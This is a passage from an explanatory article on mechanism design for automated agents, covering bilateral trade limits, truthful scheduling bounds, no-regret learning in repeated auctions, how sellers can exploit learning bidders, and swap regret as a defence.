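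No other payment rule can reduce this subsidy. If trade is efficient, a buyer with value v trades with probability v, which is the chance that the seller's cost is lower. A buyer whose value is one cent higher could also report v and get the same deals, each worth one cent more to it. If honesty is its best choice, its expected gain must be at least v cents higher than that of a buyer with value v. Adding up these increases from zero gives a buyer with value v an expected gain of at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. The same reasoning gives a seller with cost c at least (1 − c)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they must expect at least 1/3, but trade produces only 1/6, so the subsidy must average at least 1/6.

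Without a subsidy, some worthwhile trades must fail. Myerson and Satterthwaite found that, in this example, the gap between value and cost must average at least 50 cents over the trades that go ahead. If every worthwhile trade goes ahead, the gap averages only 33 cents. The designer loses least by dropping the trades with the smallest gaps, and the average reaches 50 cents when only trades with a gap of at least 25 cents remain. The expected gain is then 9/64 of a dollar, or about 14 cents.

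The double auction can reach this limit when trades happen at the average of the two named prices. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a buyer with value v offers ⅔v + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks for ⅔c + 1/4, all in dollars. If the buyer's value is 60 cents and the seller's cost is 40, the buyer offers about 48 cents and the seller asks for about 52, so they miss a trade that would have gained them 20 cents in total.

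These strategies are best only if both sides have the right beliefs about each other. Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson proved in 1987 that the only strategy-proof, voluntary and budget-balanced rules are those that post a price, either fixed or drawn at random, and let each side accept or refuse it.

| Rule | Trade happens when | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient trade, with a subsidy of 1/6 | v is above c | 1/6 | 100% |
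| Best rule without a subsidy | v is at least 25 cents above c | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 50 cents | v is above 50 cents and c is below | 1/8 | 75% |

The losses can be greater for other distributions. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best rule without a subsidy always secures at least half of the possible gain, and in some cases can't secure more. Earlier work had only shown that the worst-case share was between 32% and 74%.

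### Making participation compulsory

Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and independently Kenneth Arrow, found an efficient mechanism that balances its budget, called the *expected-externality mechanism*. The VCG mechanism charges a participant for the harm it does to the others, given what they actually report. The expected-externality mechanism instead charges for the harm the participant's report would do on average, given what everyone believes about the others' types. This charge depends only on the participant's own report, so the designer can pass the money on to the others without changing their incentives to be truthful.

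For the buyer and seller above, one version of the rule is that they trade whenever v is greater than c, and the buyer pays the seller

1/4 + (v² − c²)/2

whether or not they trade. The v²/2 is the average cost that the buyer's report imposes on the seller. The seller's payment falls by c²/2 because a higher reported cost prevents trades that the buyer would have wanted. The 1/4 divides the gains equally between the two sides.

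If the buyer's value v is 90 cents and the seller's cost c is 30 cents, the buyer pays 61 cents. Over all possible sellers, an honest buyer expects to gain v²/2 − 1/12. This is a gain of 32 cents if its value is 90 cents, but a loss of 6 cents if its value is 20 cents. Buyers with values below about 41 cents would rather stay out, and so would sellers with costs above about 59 cents.

Participation can still be voluntary if agents sign up before they know their values, because each side then expects to gain 1/12 of a dollar, or about 8 cents. Two companies whose agents will trade many times could agree to the rule in advance, as long as neither can withdraw its agent on days when it expects to lose.

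The mechanism is Bayesian incentive-compatible but not strategy-proof. If the buyer's agent learned that the seller's cost was 30 cents, it would report 31 cents instead of 90 and pay 25 cents instead of 61.

### Easier conditions for trade

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't apply when the ranges of value and cost don't overlap. If a service never costs its provider more than 10 cents and is always worth at least 20 cents to the buyer, a fixed price of 15 cents allows every trade. A fixed price can also be efficient when only a few values are possible. In one of their examples, the seller's cost is either $1 or $4 and the buyer's value is either $0 or $3, so a price of $2 allows every worthwhile trade. But if every value in between has even a small chance of occurring, no rule without a subsidy is both efficient and voluntary.

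Whether efficiency and voluntary participation are compatible also depends on who owns the item at the start. *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* finds that they often are when partners each own a share of something that one of them should end up with. A seller always gains by exaggerating its cost if the trade still goes through, but a partner who exaggerates its value may pay too much for the others' shares, because it doesn't know in advance whether it will buy or sell.

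Larger markets lose less of the possible gain from trade. Suppose three buyers value an item at 90, 80 and 60 cents, and three sellers have costs of 20, 40 and 50 cents. All three pairs should trade, for a total gain of 120 cents. The economist Preston McAfee's trade-reduction rule excludes the least valuable trade, between the buyer at 60 and the seller at 50, and uses their reports to set prices for the others. The two remaining buyers pay 60 cents each, and the two remaining sellers receive 50 cents each. No trader can improve its own price by lying, and the rule needs no subsidy, as *Efficient Two-Sided Markets with Limited Information* (2020) notes. Of the 120 cents, the traders lose 10 to the missed trade and 20 to the operator.

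### When the best outcome is too hard to compute

A bidder can gain by lying under the VCG mechanism if the designer uses a rule that only approximates the best outcome. Suppose two slots are for sale. Ana values the pair at 10 and has no use for a single slot. Ben values the first slot at 9, and Carla values the second at 9. The operator uses a quick rule that accepts bids from highest to lowest and skips any that conflict with an accepted bid. With honest bids, Ana gets both slots, for a total value of 10, although giving them to Ben and Carla would yield 18.

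If the operator uses VCG payments with this rule, Ben's agent can gain by lying. If it reports a value of 11, Ben and Carla get the slots. The others would have had a total value of 10 without Ben and now have 9, so Ben pays 1 for a slot worth 9 to him. This lie improves the outcome, but the operator can't count on that, because once agents can gain by lying, their reports may be wrong in other ways too.

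The operator could instead charge each winner the lowest bid that would still have won. Ben would then have to pay 10, so his agent would have no reason to exaggerate. Bidding truthfully is again a best choice as long as each user wants just one particular bundle, but the total value stays at 10.

### Assigning tasks to machines

In 1999, the computer scientists Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen asked how much a designer must generally give up to get truthful reports. They studied how to divide tasks among machines so that all the tasks are finished as early as possible. Each machine belongs to a different owner, and only its agent knows how long the machine would take to do each task. Each agent wants to maximize its payment minus the time its machine spends working.

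The VCG mechanism minimizes total working time, so it gives each task to the fastest machine and pays that machine the second-fastest time. This can make the last task finish much later than necessary. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten machines, and every task takes 60 minutes on the first machine and 61 on any other. The VCG mechanism gives all ten tasks to the first machine, which needs ten hours, although giving one task to each machine would finish everything in 61 minutes. This example is adapted from *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (Li, 2026).

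With n machines, the VCG mechanism produces a schedule that takes at most n times as long as the fastest one. A schedule's finishing time is at most the total working time of its machines. VCG minimizes that total, so its total is no larger than the fastest schedule's, which is at most n times the fastest schedule's finishing time. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee a smaller factor.

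Roberts's theorem doesn't settle this, because it assumes that participants can assign any values to the outcomes. Here an agent cares only about its own machine's tasks, which leaves room for other strategy-proof rules. By 2020, researchers had shown only that the factor must be at least 3. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) then showed that no deterministic strategy-proof rule can guarantee a factor below n.

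Their result holds even if the designer has unlimited time to compute the schedule. With 100 machines, a rule that must secure truthful reports can produce a schedule that takes up to 100 times as long as necessary. If the running times are public, by contrast, a fast algorithm can always find a schedule that finishes within twice the best time, according to Li.

The proof uses a property of every strategy-proof rule. If an agent reports shorter times for the tasks its machine received and longer times for those it didn't, its machine must still receive the same tasks. Christodoulou and colleagues then look for a case in which one central machine shares a single task with each of the other n − 1 machines, and no third machine can do that task in a reasonable time. They show that any rule with a bounded factor can be led into a case like this:

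1. Each of the other machines would need about an hour for its shared task.
2. The central machine would need about n − 1 hours for all the shared tasks together, yet the rule gives it all of them.
3. The central machine also has a one-hour task that no other machine can do, so it finishes after about n hours, although everything could have been done in one.

The hard part is showing that a rule can't avoid all such cases by making one task's assignment depend on the reported times for another.

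Letting the rule make random choices roughly halves the factor. Li proved that no rule can guarantee an average finishing time below (n + 1)/2 times the best, even if telling the truth only has to be best on average over the rule's random choices. *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2026) and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (Wang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) proved the same limit. Suppose that in the case above each shared task takes an hour on either of its two machines. A rule that treats the machines alike and considers each task separately gives the central machine half of the shared tasks on average, so that machine works for an average of 1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2 hours. A rule that considers all the tasks together could detect that the central machine is overloaded, but Li showed that truthfulness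 prevents it from using this information effectively. Li also found a rule that achieves the limit exactly for seven or more machines, and reports that ChatGPT discovered the main proof.

These factors all describe the worst case over every possible combination of running times, and a designer can do much better in easier cases. Christodoulou and colleagues note that if the tasks have known sizes and each machine's only secret is its overall speed, strategy-proof rules can find the best schedule, or find a nearly optimal one quickly. The theorems also assume that payments depend only on reports. An operator who can measure how long each task really took can also base payments on what actually happened, as the buyer did in Porter and colleagues' mechanism for agents that may fail.

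### Which limits depend on how participants think

The voting theorem, Roberts's theorem and the scheduling bound for deterministic mechanisms make no assumption about how participants reason. Their proofs compare the outcomes of an agent's possible reports while the others' reports stay fixed, so they apply to any participant, human or machine, that would lie if it gained by doing so. A participant's abilities do affect whether it finds a profitable lie. People may not bother to work out how to vote strategically, but software that can predict the other votes can check all six possible rankings of three plans.

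Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem assumes that each side chooses its best report given correct beliefs about the other, but *Mechanism Design without Rational Expectations* (2023) extends the result to many kinds of participants who reason less well. There are exceptions. Terri Kneeland showed in 2022 that efficient and voluntary trade can be possible if the designer accepts any of several payment rules instead of insisting on one.

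The mechanisms that work around the theorem depend more on what participants believe. The expected-externality mechanism and Chatterjee and Samuelson's equilibrium both require agents to have correct beliefs about each other, while a fixed price requires only that each agent can tell whether a deal is good for its user.

All these limits would disappear if agents were honest even when it hurt their users. A buyer and a seller with such agents could trade at a price halfway between v and c whenever v was greater than c, without a subsidy. But a buyer who valued the item at 90 cents would then gain about 20 cents on average, and could gain 27 cents by switching to an agent that reported a value of 60 cents.

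## Do the guarantees survive when participants learn by trial and error?

Bidding by the two-thirds rule in the first-price auction takes detailed knowledge of the rivals and some calculation. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) argues that few participants will prepare so carefully for auctions that recur constantly and matter little individually, as in online advertising. The rules may also be secret. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) points out that search engines don't generally publish how they set minimum prices. *Dynamic First Price Auctions Robust to Heterogeneous Buyers* (Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues, 2019) adds that buyers of display ads often can't check whether a seller has followed its announced rules. An agent in this position can only try different bids and shift towards those that have paid best.

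### Regret

Write uₜ(a) for what action a would have earned in round t, given what everyone else did, and aₜ for the action the agent actually took. Its *regret* after T rounds is

R = maxₐ Σₜ uₜ(a) − Σₜ uₜ(aₜ).

If Ana's agent earned $2,000 over 1,000 auctions and the best fixed bid would have earned $2,300, its regret is $300, or 30 cents per round. A *no-regret learner* is an algorithm whose average regret per round goes to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the other participants do.

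Always choosing the action with the highest total payoff so far is not a no-regret strategy. Suppose there are two actions, and in every round the one that is ahead earns 0 while the other earns 1. The agent earns nothing, although sticking with either action would have earned 1 in about half the rounds. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every deterministic algorithm has this weakness, so a no-regret learner must randomize.

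The best-known no-regret algorithm is *multiplicative weights*:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Pick an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Work out what each action would have earned in that round. Multiply its weight by (1 + ε)^(u/h), where u is that payoff, h is the largest possible payoff and ε is the learning rate.
4. Go back to step 2.

Suppose Ana's agent can bid 6 or 8 in a first-price auction for a slot worth 10 to her, so h is 4. Setting ε to 1, far higher than usual, makes the changes easy to see.

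| Round | Highest rival bid | Bid 6 would earn | Bid 8 would earn | New weights | Chance of bidding 6 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 and 1.41 | 59% |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 and 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 2 and 2.83 | 41% |

The agent earns 4.83 on average over the three rounds. Always bidding 8 would have earned 6, so its regret is 1.17.

With k actions and a well-chosen ε, the average regret per round is at most 2h√(ln k / T). For 100 possible bids and a largest payoff h of $10, this bound is 43 cents after T = 10,000 rounds and 4 cents after a million.

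An agent that sees only the result of its own bid can use a variant called EXP3. The agent occasionally tries a random action, and divides each payoff it observes by the probability with which it chose that action. The payoff from a bid it makes one time in ten is therefore multiplied by ten, which makes its payoff estimates correct on average.

### Where learners end up

Suppose a mediator picks one past round at random and privately tells each agent to repeat its action from that round. The record of play is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* if no agent would do better on average by committing in advance to one fixed action instead. This is also the condition for every agent to have no regret, so when all the agents are no-regret learners, their record of play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium.

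Participants' behaviour need not settle down. In one of Hartline's examples, two players of a version of rock-paper-scissors always play the best response to the other's last move. They cycle through the same six pairs of moves forever, yet neither has any regret.

Every ordinary equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the reverse is not true. A guarantee for learners therefore has to cover more outcomes than a guarantee for participants in an ordinary equilibrium.

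### Why learners still achieve at least half the possible value

Suppose the operator sells a slot by first-price auction every day, and Ana values it at 10, more than anyone else does. Let p be the price, which is the highest bid, on a given day. If Ana's agent had bid 5 that day, it would have either won and gained 5, or lost and gained 0. It would have lost only if a rival bid at least 5, in which case p is at least 5. Either way, it would have gained at least 5 − p.

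An agent without regret does at least as well as it would have done by bidding 5 every day, so Ana's average gain is at least 5 minus the average price. The other users gain at least 0 on average, because their agents could always have bid 0. The total value is the users' gains plus the operator's revenue. The operator's average revenue is the average price, so the average total value is at least 5, half of the best possible 10.

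The argument doesn't require anyone to know their rivals' values or to reach an equilibrium. Roughgarden and colleagues describe a general version of it. A mechanism is *(λ, μ)-smooth*, with μ at least 1, if for any types each participant has some action aᵢ*, possibly random, such that whatever actions a the participants take,

Σᵢ Uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ) ≥ λ × (best total value) − μ × (revenue under a).

No-regret learners in a (λ, μ)-smooth mechanism achieve at least λ/μ of the best total value in the long run. The argument above shows that the first-price auction is (½, 1)-smooth.

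A better choice of aᵢ* raises the guarantee to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Ana's agent can draw a random bid x between 0 and 6.32, with probability density 1/(10 − x). Winning with a bid of x gains her 10 − x, and this gain times the density is 1. So if the highest rival bid is p, her expected gain is the length of the interval from p to 6.32, or 6.32 − p. Replacing 5 with 6.32 in the rest of the argument gives a total value of at least 6.32.

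The 63% guarantee carries over to many items sold at once in separate first-price auctions, if the items aren't worth more in combination than apart. It can't be improved in that setting. Suppose two users each need one of two identical slots, and each agent can bid on only one. In one equilibrium, each agent picks a slot at random, so half the time both bid on the same slot and the other goes unused. On average they fill 1.5 of the 2 slots. With many users and the same number of slots, about 37% of the slots receive no bid.

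No such guarantee holds for arbitrary preferences, such as for bundles of complementary tools. In an *all-pay auction*, where every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins, the same method guarantees half the best value. That result applies to contests in which several agents do the work and only the best one earns a reward.

### Second-price auctions need an extra condition

The second-price auction is strategy-proof, but the no-regret condition alone guarantees very little in it. In the reckless equilibrium, Ben's agent bids 20 and the others bid 0. No agent has any regret, even if this happens every day and Ben values the slot at only 1, in which case the total value is 1 instead of 10.

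Welfare guarantees for second-price formats therefore assume that agents don't overbid. *Learning in Auctions* (Daskalakis and Syrgkanis, 2015) describes one version of this condition, in which an agent's bids on any set of items never add up to more than the set is worth to its user.

With a single slot, this restores the guarantee of one half. Let q be the highest bid against Ana on a given day. Her agent would have gained 10 − q each day by always bidding 10, so the average total value is at least 10 minus the average q. The average total value is also at least the average q, because nobody overbids and Ana values the slot most, so whoever wins values it at q or more. These two lower bounds add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more.

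### When learning is too hard to compute

Multiplicative weights keeps a weight for every action. An agent that bids on 30 items at once, with ten possible bids for each, has 10³⁰ actions, which is too many to track. A more efficient algorithm can't solve this problem in general. Daskalakis and Syrgkanis proved that, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of items) can guarantee vanishing regret in simultaneous second-price auctions. This is true even if the agent's user needs just one item and values all of them equally, and even if the rival bids come from a fixed distribution.

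The proof starts with the problem of finding the best combination of bids against a given list of possible rival bids. This problem involves no learning, but it is already too hard to solve quickly, even approximately. A fast no-regret learner could solve it by practising on random entries from the list, so no such learner can exist.

With separate auctions, the designer avoids the hard search that the VCG mechanism requires, but each agent faces a hard bidding problem.

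Daskalakis and Syrgkanis also propose an easier goal, *no-envy learning*. The agent compares its results with what its user would have gained by buying the best fixed bundle every round at that round's prices. For a broad class of preferences without complementary items, an agent that can quickly work out its favourite bundle at given prices can reach this goal in polynomial time, and the welfare guarantees still hold.

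### Do real bidders behave like this?

Denis Nekipelov and colleagues studied advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing in 2015. Braverman and colleagues report that most of the bidders behaved consistently with no-regret learning, meaning that each would have little or no regret at some value per click.

The method turns each alternative bid into a limit on what a click is worth to the advertiser. Suppose an advertiser's bids brought 100 clicks for $200. A higher fixed bid would have brought 150 clicks for $350, and a lower one 60 clicks for $100. If the advertiser doesn't regret passing up the higher bid, the 50 extra clicks were worth at most $150, so a click is worth at most $3. If it doesn't regret passing up the lower bid, the 40 clicks it would have lost were worth at least $100, so a click is worth at least $2.50. When the limits contradict each other, the analyst picks the value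 that leaves the smallest regret.

This test is fairly lenient because the analyst chooses the value that makes the bidder look best. Predicting behaviour is a harder test. In later work covered by Hartline's review, regret-based models predicted behaviour better than classical economic models, both in experiments with people and in advertising auctions after a change in supply. Hartline also notes that bids in frequent ad auctions often move in cycles, which a fixed equilibrium strategy would not produce.

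### How a seller can exploit a learner

The welfare bounds assume that the rules stay the same from round to round. The total value in these bounds includes the seller's revenue, so the bounds can hold even if the buyers gain nothing.

Braverman and colleagues studied a seller who changes the rules over time and knows that the buyer uses a *mean-based learner*. Such an algorithm almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is clearly below the best. More precisely, if an action's total is more than γT below the best, the algorithm plays it with probability at most γ, where γ goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Multiplicative weights and EXP3 are mean-based.

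In their example, scaled here to 1,200 rounds, the buyer's value for an item is 25 cents in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. A fixed price of 25 cents, 50 cents or $1 earns the seller $300 in total, and no other fixed price earns more. Myerson proved in 1981 that a seller facing one buyer in one round can't beat the best fixed price.

Now suppose the seller accepts only bids of $0 or $1, and a bid of $0 wins nothing. For the first 600 rounds, a bid of $1 wins the item for free. After that, the item costs $1. The agent learns separately for each value which bid is better.

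| Value | Each purchase in rounds 1–600 | Each purchase in rounds 601–1,200 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | gains 25 cents | loses 75 cents | stops buying at round 800 |
| 50 cents | gains 50 cents | loses 50 cents | buys until the end |
| $1 | gains $1 | gains nothing | buys until the end |

The agent keeps overpaying because bidding $1 still has a better total record than bidding $0. From round 601 to round 800 it always buys, which brings in $200. In the last 400 rounds it buys half the time, which brings in another $200. The seller earns $400 instead of $300.

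All 1,200 items together are worth $600 to the buyer. The seller can bring its revenue as close to $600 as it likes by offering more bid levels, each with its own free and expensive periods. It doesn't need to know how the buyer's values are distributed. Zhao (2026), in *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions*, notes that later work extended this attack to several buyers. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023) explains that a no-regret learner does about as well as it would by always bidding 0, so the seller can take the user's whole surplus but not much more.

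Even a sensible agent may keep buying after the price jumps, because it can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly. Braverman and colleagues argue that the need to stop is obvious only to someone who knows the seller's plan.

An agent that never bids above its user's value avoids the worst of this, but not all of it. Suppose the seller runs a first-price auction with a minimum bid of 50 cents for the first 400 rounds and 25 cents afterwards. When the value is $1, bidding 50 cents earns the agent so much more than bidding 25 cents in the early rounds that it never switches to the lower bid. The seller earns $350. A falling minimum price looks like an ordinary business practice, so a user would struggle to recognise it as exploitation.

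### Swap regret as a defence

*Swap regret* is a stricter measure. It compares the agent's earnings with what it would have earned by consistently replacing each action a with some other action f(a):

R_swap = max over f of Σₜ [uₜ(f(aₜ)) − uₜ(aₜ)].

Hartline gives a game that shows the difference. A leader, who could be the designer, chooses Up or Down, and a learner chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the learner's second, with one small payoff set to 0.1.

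| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the leader publicly commits to a strategy, even a randomized one, and the learner plays its best reply, the most the leader can average is 0. This maximum is the leader's *Stackelberg value*.

Against a mean-based learner, the leader can play Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals for Left, Middle and Right are 50, −500 and 0, so it has been playing Left. Fifty rounds of Down bring Left's total down to 0, and the learner switches to Right. Middle would now earn the learner 1 per round, but its total is −450 at the switch and reaches 0 only at the end. The learner therefore plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the leader collects 900.

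The learner has no regret, since no fixed action would have earned more than its total of 0. But its swap regret is 450, because playing Middle whenever it played Right would have earned 1 each time. A learner without swap regret judges Right only by the rounds in which it played Right, so it would soon switch to Middle, and the leader's plan would fail.

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* that this defence works in every game of this type, where there is no private information. If the learner has no swap regret, each action it plays is close to a best reply to the leader's average behaviour in the rounds where the learner plays that action. The leader therefore can't average more than the Stackelberg value over the rounds for any one action, or overall.

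They also proved that a learner with two actions is safe without special precautions. The only possible swaps are always playing one action, always playing the other, or exchanging the two, and the regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets. A leader can still get almost its Stackelberg value from any no-regret learner, as long as none of the learner's actions is redundant.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one without swap regret. The agent runs one copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy learns what would have been best in the rounds when the agent took that action. This slows learning. With k actions, Hartline's bound on average swap regret is √k times the bound on ordinary regret, so an agent with 100 possible bids may need 100 times as many rounds to bring swap regret down to the same level.

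### Private information calls for more

In Braverman and colleagues' example, a guarantee of no ordinary swap regret would not have protected the buyer, because the agent can lose money for hundreds of rounds without any such regret. When its value is 50 cents, the agent bids $1 in every round and breaks even, and it would also have broken even by bidding 0 in all those rounds. When its value is 25 cents, swapping bids doesn't help either.

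The agent should regret not behaving at 50 cents as it did at 25 cents. If it had stopped buying at round 800, it would have kept part of its early gains. Braverman and colleagues built an algorithm that also compares its results at each value with those it would have achieved by behaving as it would at each lower value.

This comparison closely resembles incentive compatibility. An agent with no regret wouldn't have done better by acting as if its value were 25 cents, just as a participant in a truthful auction doesn't gain by reporting 25 cents. Averaged over all rounds, the buyer's purchases and payments therefore satisfy the same inequalities as in a truthful auction, and the seller can't earn more than Myerson's optimum ($300 in the example), apart from an excess that becomes negligible per round.

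Zhao reports that, for games with private information in general, researchers have found stronger versions of swap regret that are necessary and sufficient to prevent such manipulation. An early algorithm for this took exponential time, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found an efficient one in 2025.

### Work from 2026

Zhao shows that even multiplicative weights can be safe in single-item auctions if the agent uses it to adjust a bidding plan for all of its user's possible values, rather than to choose individual bids. In this plan, a higher value never leads to a lower bid, so the plan can be described by the share of values assigned to each bid. For example, the agent might bid 0 for the lowest half of values, 25 cents for the next quarter and 50 cents for the top quarter. After each round, the agent calculates how much a slight increase in each share would have changed its expected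 gain, and multiplicative weights uses these figures as payoffs.

If all bidders do this, the seller's total revenue exceeds that of a series of truthful auctions by at most the combined regret of their learning algorithms. Myerson's optimum therefore caps average revenue in the long run. Kumar and colleagues proved this in 2024 for one algorithm in first-price auctions. Zhao's result holds for any no-regret algorithm, even if the seller changes the auction format every round, as long as a higher bid never reduces the chance of winning and a bid of 0 costs nothing. With multiplicative weights, the limit on the seller's excess revenue grows in proportion to √T, compared with T^(3/4) for Braverman and colleagues' algorithm. Over a million rounds, these come to 1,000 and about 32,000, before constant factors.

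Zhao's guarantee requires the agent to know how often its user has each value, which assumes the user has told it the truth. It also requires the seller to reveal the auction format and all the bids after each round, and many ad buyers don't get that information.

Learners without swap regret are also good for a seller who doesn't try to exploit them. In *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions*, Ipsen and Skoulakis (2026) assume that values are fixed, nobody overbids and bids come in equal steps. Average revenue then approaches at least the second-highest value, minus a few steps. If Ana's value is 10 and Ben's is 8, the operator would earn about 8, as in a truthful second-price auction.

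Earlier results implied this only in the limit or after an enormous number of rounds. Ipsen and Skoulakis proved that about k⁵/ε² rounds are enough to come within roughly ε of that level, where ε is a fraction of the highest possible bid. With k = 20 steps and an ε of 5%, that is over a billion rounds. An ad exchange that holds an auction every millisecond would take about two weeks to run that many, while a computing cluster that sells one slot a minute would take more than 2,000 years. In their experiments, revenue converged faster than the theory guarantees.

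An agent that plans ahead isn't necessarily safer than one that learns. In the 1,200-round example, a seller who can commit to its promises might offer all the items together for $590. The agent can predict that they will be worth about $600 to its user, so it would accept if the only alternative were to get nothing. Agrawal and colleagues designed a first-price auction that bundles items across rounds in this way without knowing which buyers plan ahead. It sets minimum prices based on each buyer's history and briefly excludes buyers who have won a lot recently. With any mixture of buyers, it earns a constant fraction of the best achievable revenue. The best achievable revenue is close to the full value of the items for buyers who plan far enough ahead, but only Myerson's optimum for those who think one round at a time or use ordinary no-regret learning.

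## Should people tell the truth to the agents that learn for them?

A learning agent relies on its user to tell it what winning an auction is worth. Advertisers, for example, enter a value per click on a website, often one run by the auction platform, and a program then bids for them in a long series of auctions. A strategy-proof auction gives the agent a reason to bid truthfully, but the user may still gain by lying to the agent about the value.

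### The game between users

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, treat the choice of what to tell one's agent as a game in its own right. User i has a true type tᵢ and gives its agent a report rᵢ. The agents then play for T rounds, each trying to maximize its user's utility as if the report were true. If aₖ stands for what all the agents do in round k, the user's average utility is

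Uᵢ(r₁, …, rₙ; tᵢ) = (1/T) Σₖ uᵢ(aₖ; tᵢ).

Users' reports affect the agents' actions, but each user's true type determines what those actions are worth to that user. Kolumbus and Nisan call the game *manipulation-free* if honest reports by all users form an equilibrium.

A user may have reason to mislead their own agent, even when it is a no-regret learner. The other agents are learning too, and what they do depends on how this agent behaves, so misleading it can change what they learn.

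### Why the losing agent never learns its true value

In *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied repeated second-price auctions between two agents that use multiplicative weights. The users' values stay fixed, and no agent bids above the value it was given. Suppose Ana's agent is given a value of $10 and Carla's is given a value of $5. The table shows what Carla's agent would earn from three bids.

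| Ana's agent bids | Carla's agent bids 2 | Carla's agent bids 4 | Carla's agent bids 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | gains 4 | gains 4 | gains 4 |
| 3 | gains 0 | gains 2 | gains 2 |
| 4.50 | gains 0 | gains 0 | gains 0.50 |
| 7 | gains 0 | gains 0 | gains 0 |

For Carla's agent, a bid of 5 never does worse than a lower one, so the agent never becomes less likely to bid 5. If only whole-dollar bids are possible, it starts with six equally likely bids and keeps bidding 5 at least one time in six. Whenever it bids 5, a bid of 6 or more would win Ana the slot and gain her 5, while a bid below 5 would lose. Ana's agent therefore soon stops bidding 5 or less.

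From then on, the last row of the table always applies to Carla's agent. All its bids earn nothing, so their weights stop changing. The early rounds made higher bids somewhat more likely, but there were too few rounds to eliminate the lower bids. A smaller learning rate lengthens this early phase, but it also makes each round change the weights less.

Ana's agent ends up spreading its bids evenly between 5 and 10, because every bid in that range wins at the same price. That price is Carla's agent's bid, which is often well below 5. In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, scaled to these values, the price averaged about $2.70. The right user wins, but the operator earns little more than half of what truthful bidding would bring in.

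These low bids are consistent with equilibrium. If Ana's agent always bids above $5, Carla's agent can't gain by changing its bid. This equilibrium doesn't require any agent to bid more than the slot is worth to its user, unlike the one in which Ben's agent wins by bidding $20.

### Gaining by exaggerating

Now suppose Carla's rival is Dan, who values the slot at $4. If both users are honest, Dan's agent almost always loses. If Dan tells his agent that the slot is worth $10, the agents behave exactly as they did for Ana and Carla. Dan then wins nearly every round, even though he values the slot less than Carla does. He pays about $2.70 on average and gains about $1.30 per round.

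Dan does better if he exaggerates even more. His agent then makes fewer low bids early on, so Carla's agent has less chance to learn that higher bids are profitable. As Dan's report rises, the average price falls towards $2.50, half the value Carla reported.

Carla can defend herself by exaggerating too. If she reports $9, outbidding her agent would cost Dan about $4.50 per round, more than the slot is worth to him. Kolumbus and Nisan found many equilibria between the users. In each, one user exaggerates as much as possible and the other reports a value low enough that winning is still worthwhile for the first. Either Dan or Carla could win, and the theory gives no good reason to expect one equilibrium rather than another. The operator can't predict its revenue either, because the price depends on the losing user's report.

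The result depends on how fast the agents learn relative to each other. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) shows that the losing agent in a second-price auction learns to bid its value if its learning rate is much higher than the winner's. If its rate is equal or lower, it keeps underbidding. The same underbidding occurs generally in truthful auctions without randomness, as long as the winner gains something under truthful bidding.

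It also matters that the same user always has the higher value. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, earlier work found that agents learn to bid truthfully in second-price auctions if each user's value is redrawn each round. In that case, an agent that usually loses sometimes faces a rival with a low value, so it keeps learning which bids are better.

### Why the first-price auction becomes truthful for users

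In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so Ana's agent does learn to prefer a winning bid of $6 to one of $9. It lowers its bids until Carla's agent starts to win, and Carla's agent then learns from those wins to bid higher. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that if both agents are mean-based learners and settle into a stable pattern, Ana's agent wins almost every round at a price close to $5.

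The proof uses the fact that a mean-based learner stops making a bid if another bid never does worse against the rival's regular bids and sometimes does better. Suppose bids are in whole cents and the lowest bid that Ana's agent still regularly makes is $4. The lowest bid that Carla's agent regularly makes could be higher, lower or the same.

- If it is higher, Ana's $4 bid never wins. A bid of $5.01 always wins and gains her $4.99, so her agent would have dropped the $4 bid.
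- If it is lower, that bid never wins for Carla. A bid of $4.98 would beat Ana's $4 bid and gain Carla 2 cents, so her agent would have dropped its lowest bid.
- If it is also $4, the two agents sometimes tie, and Ana then gets the slot half the time. A bid of $4.01 would win her all those rounds for one more cent, so her agent would have dropped the $4 bid.

The same argument rules out every bid by Ana's agent below $4.98. Her agent also has no reason to bid above $5.01, because a bid of $5.01 always wins.

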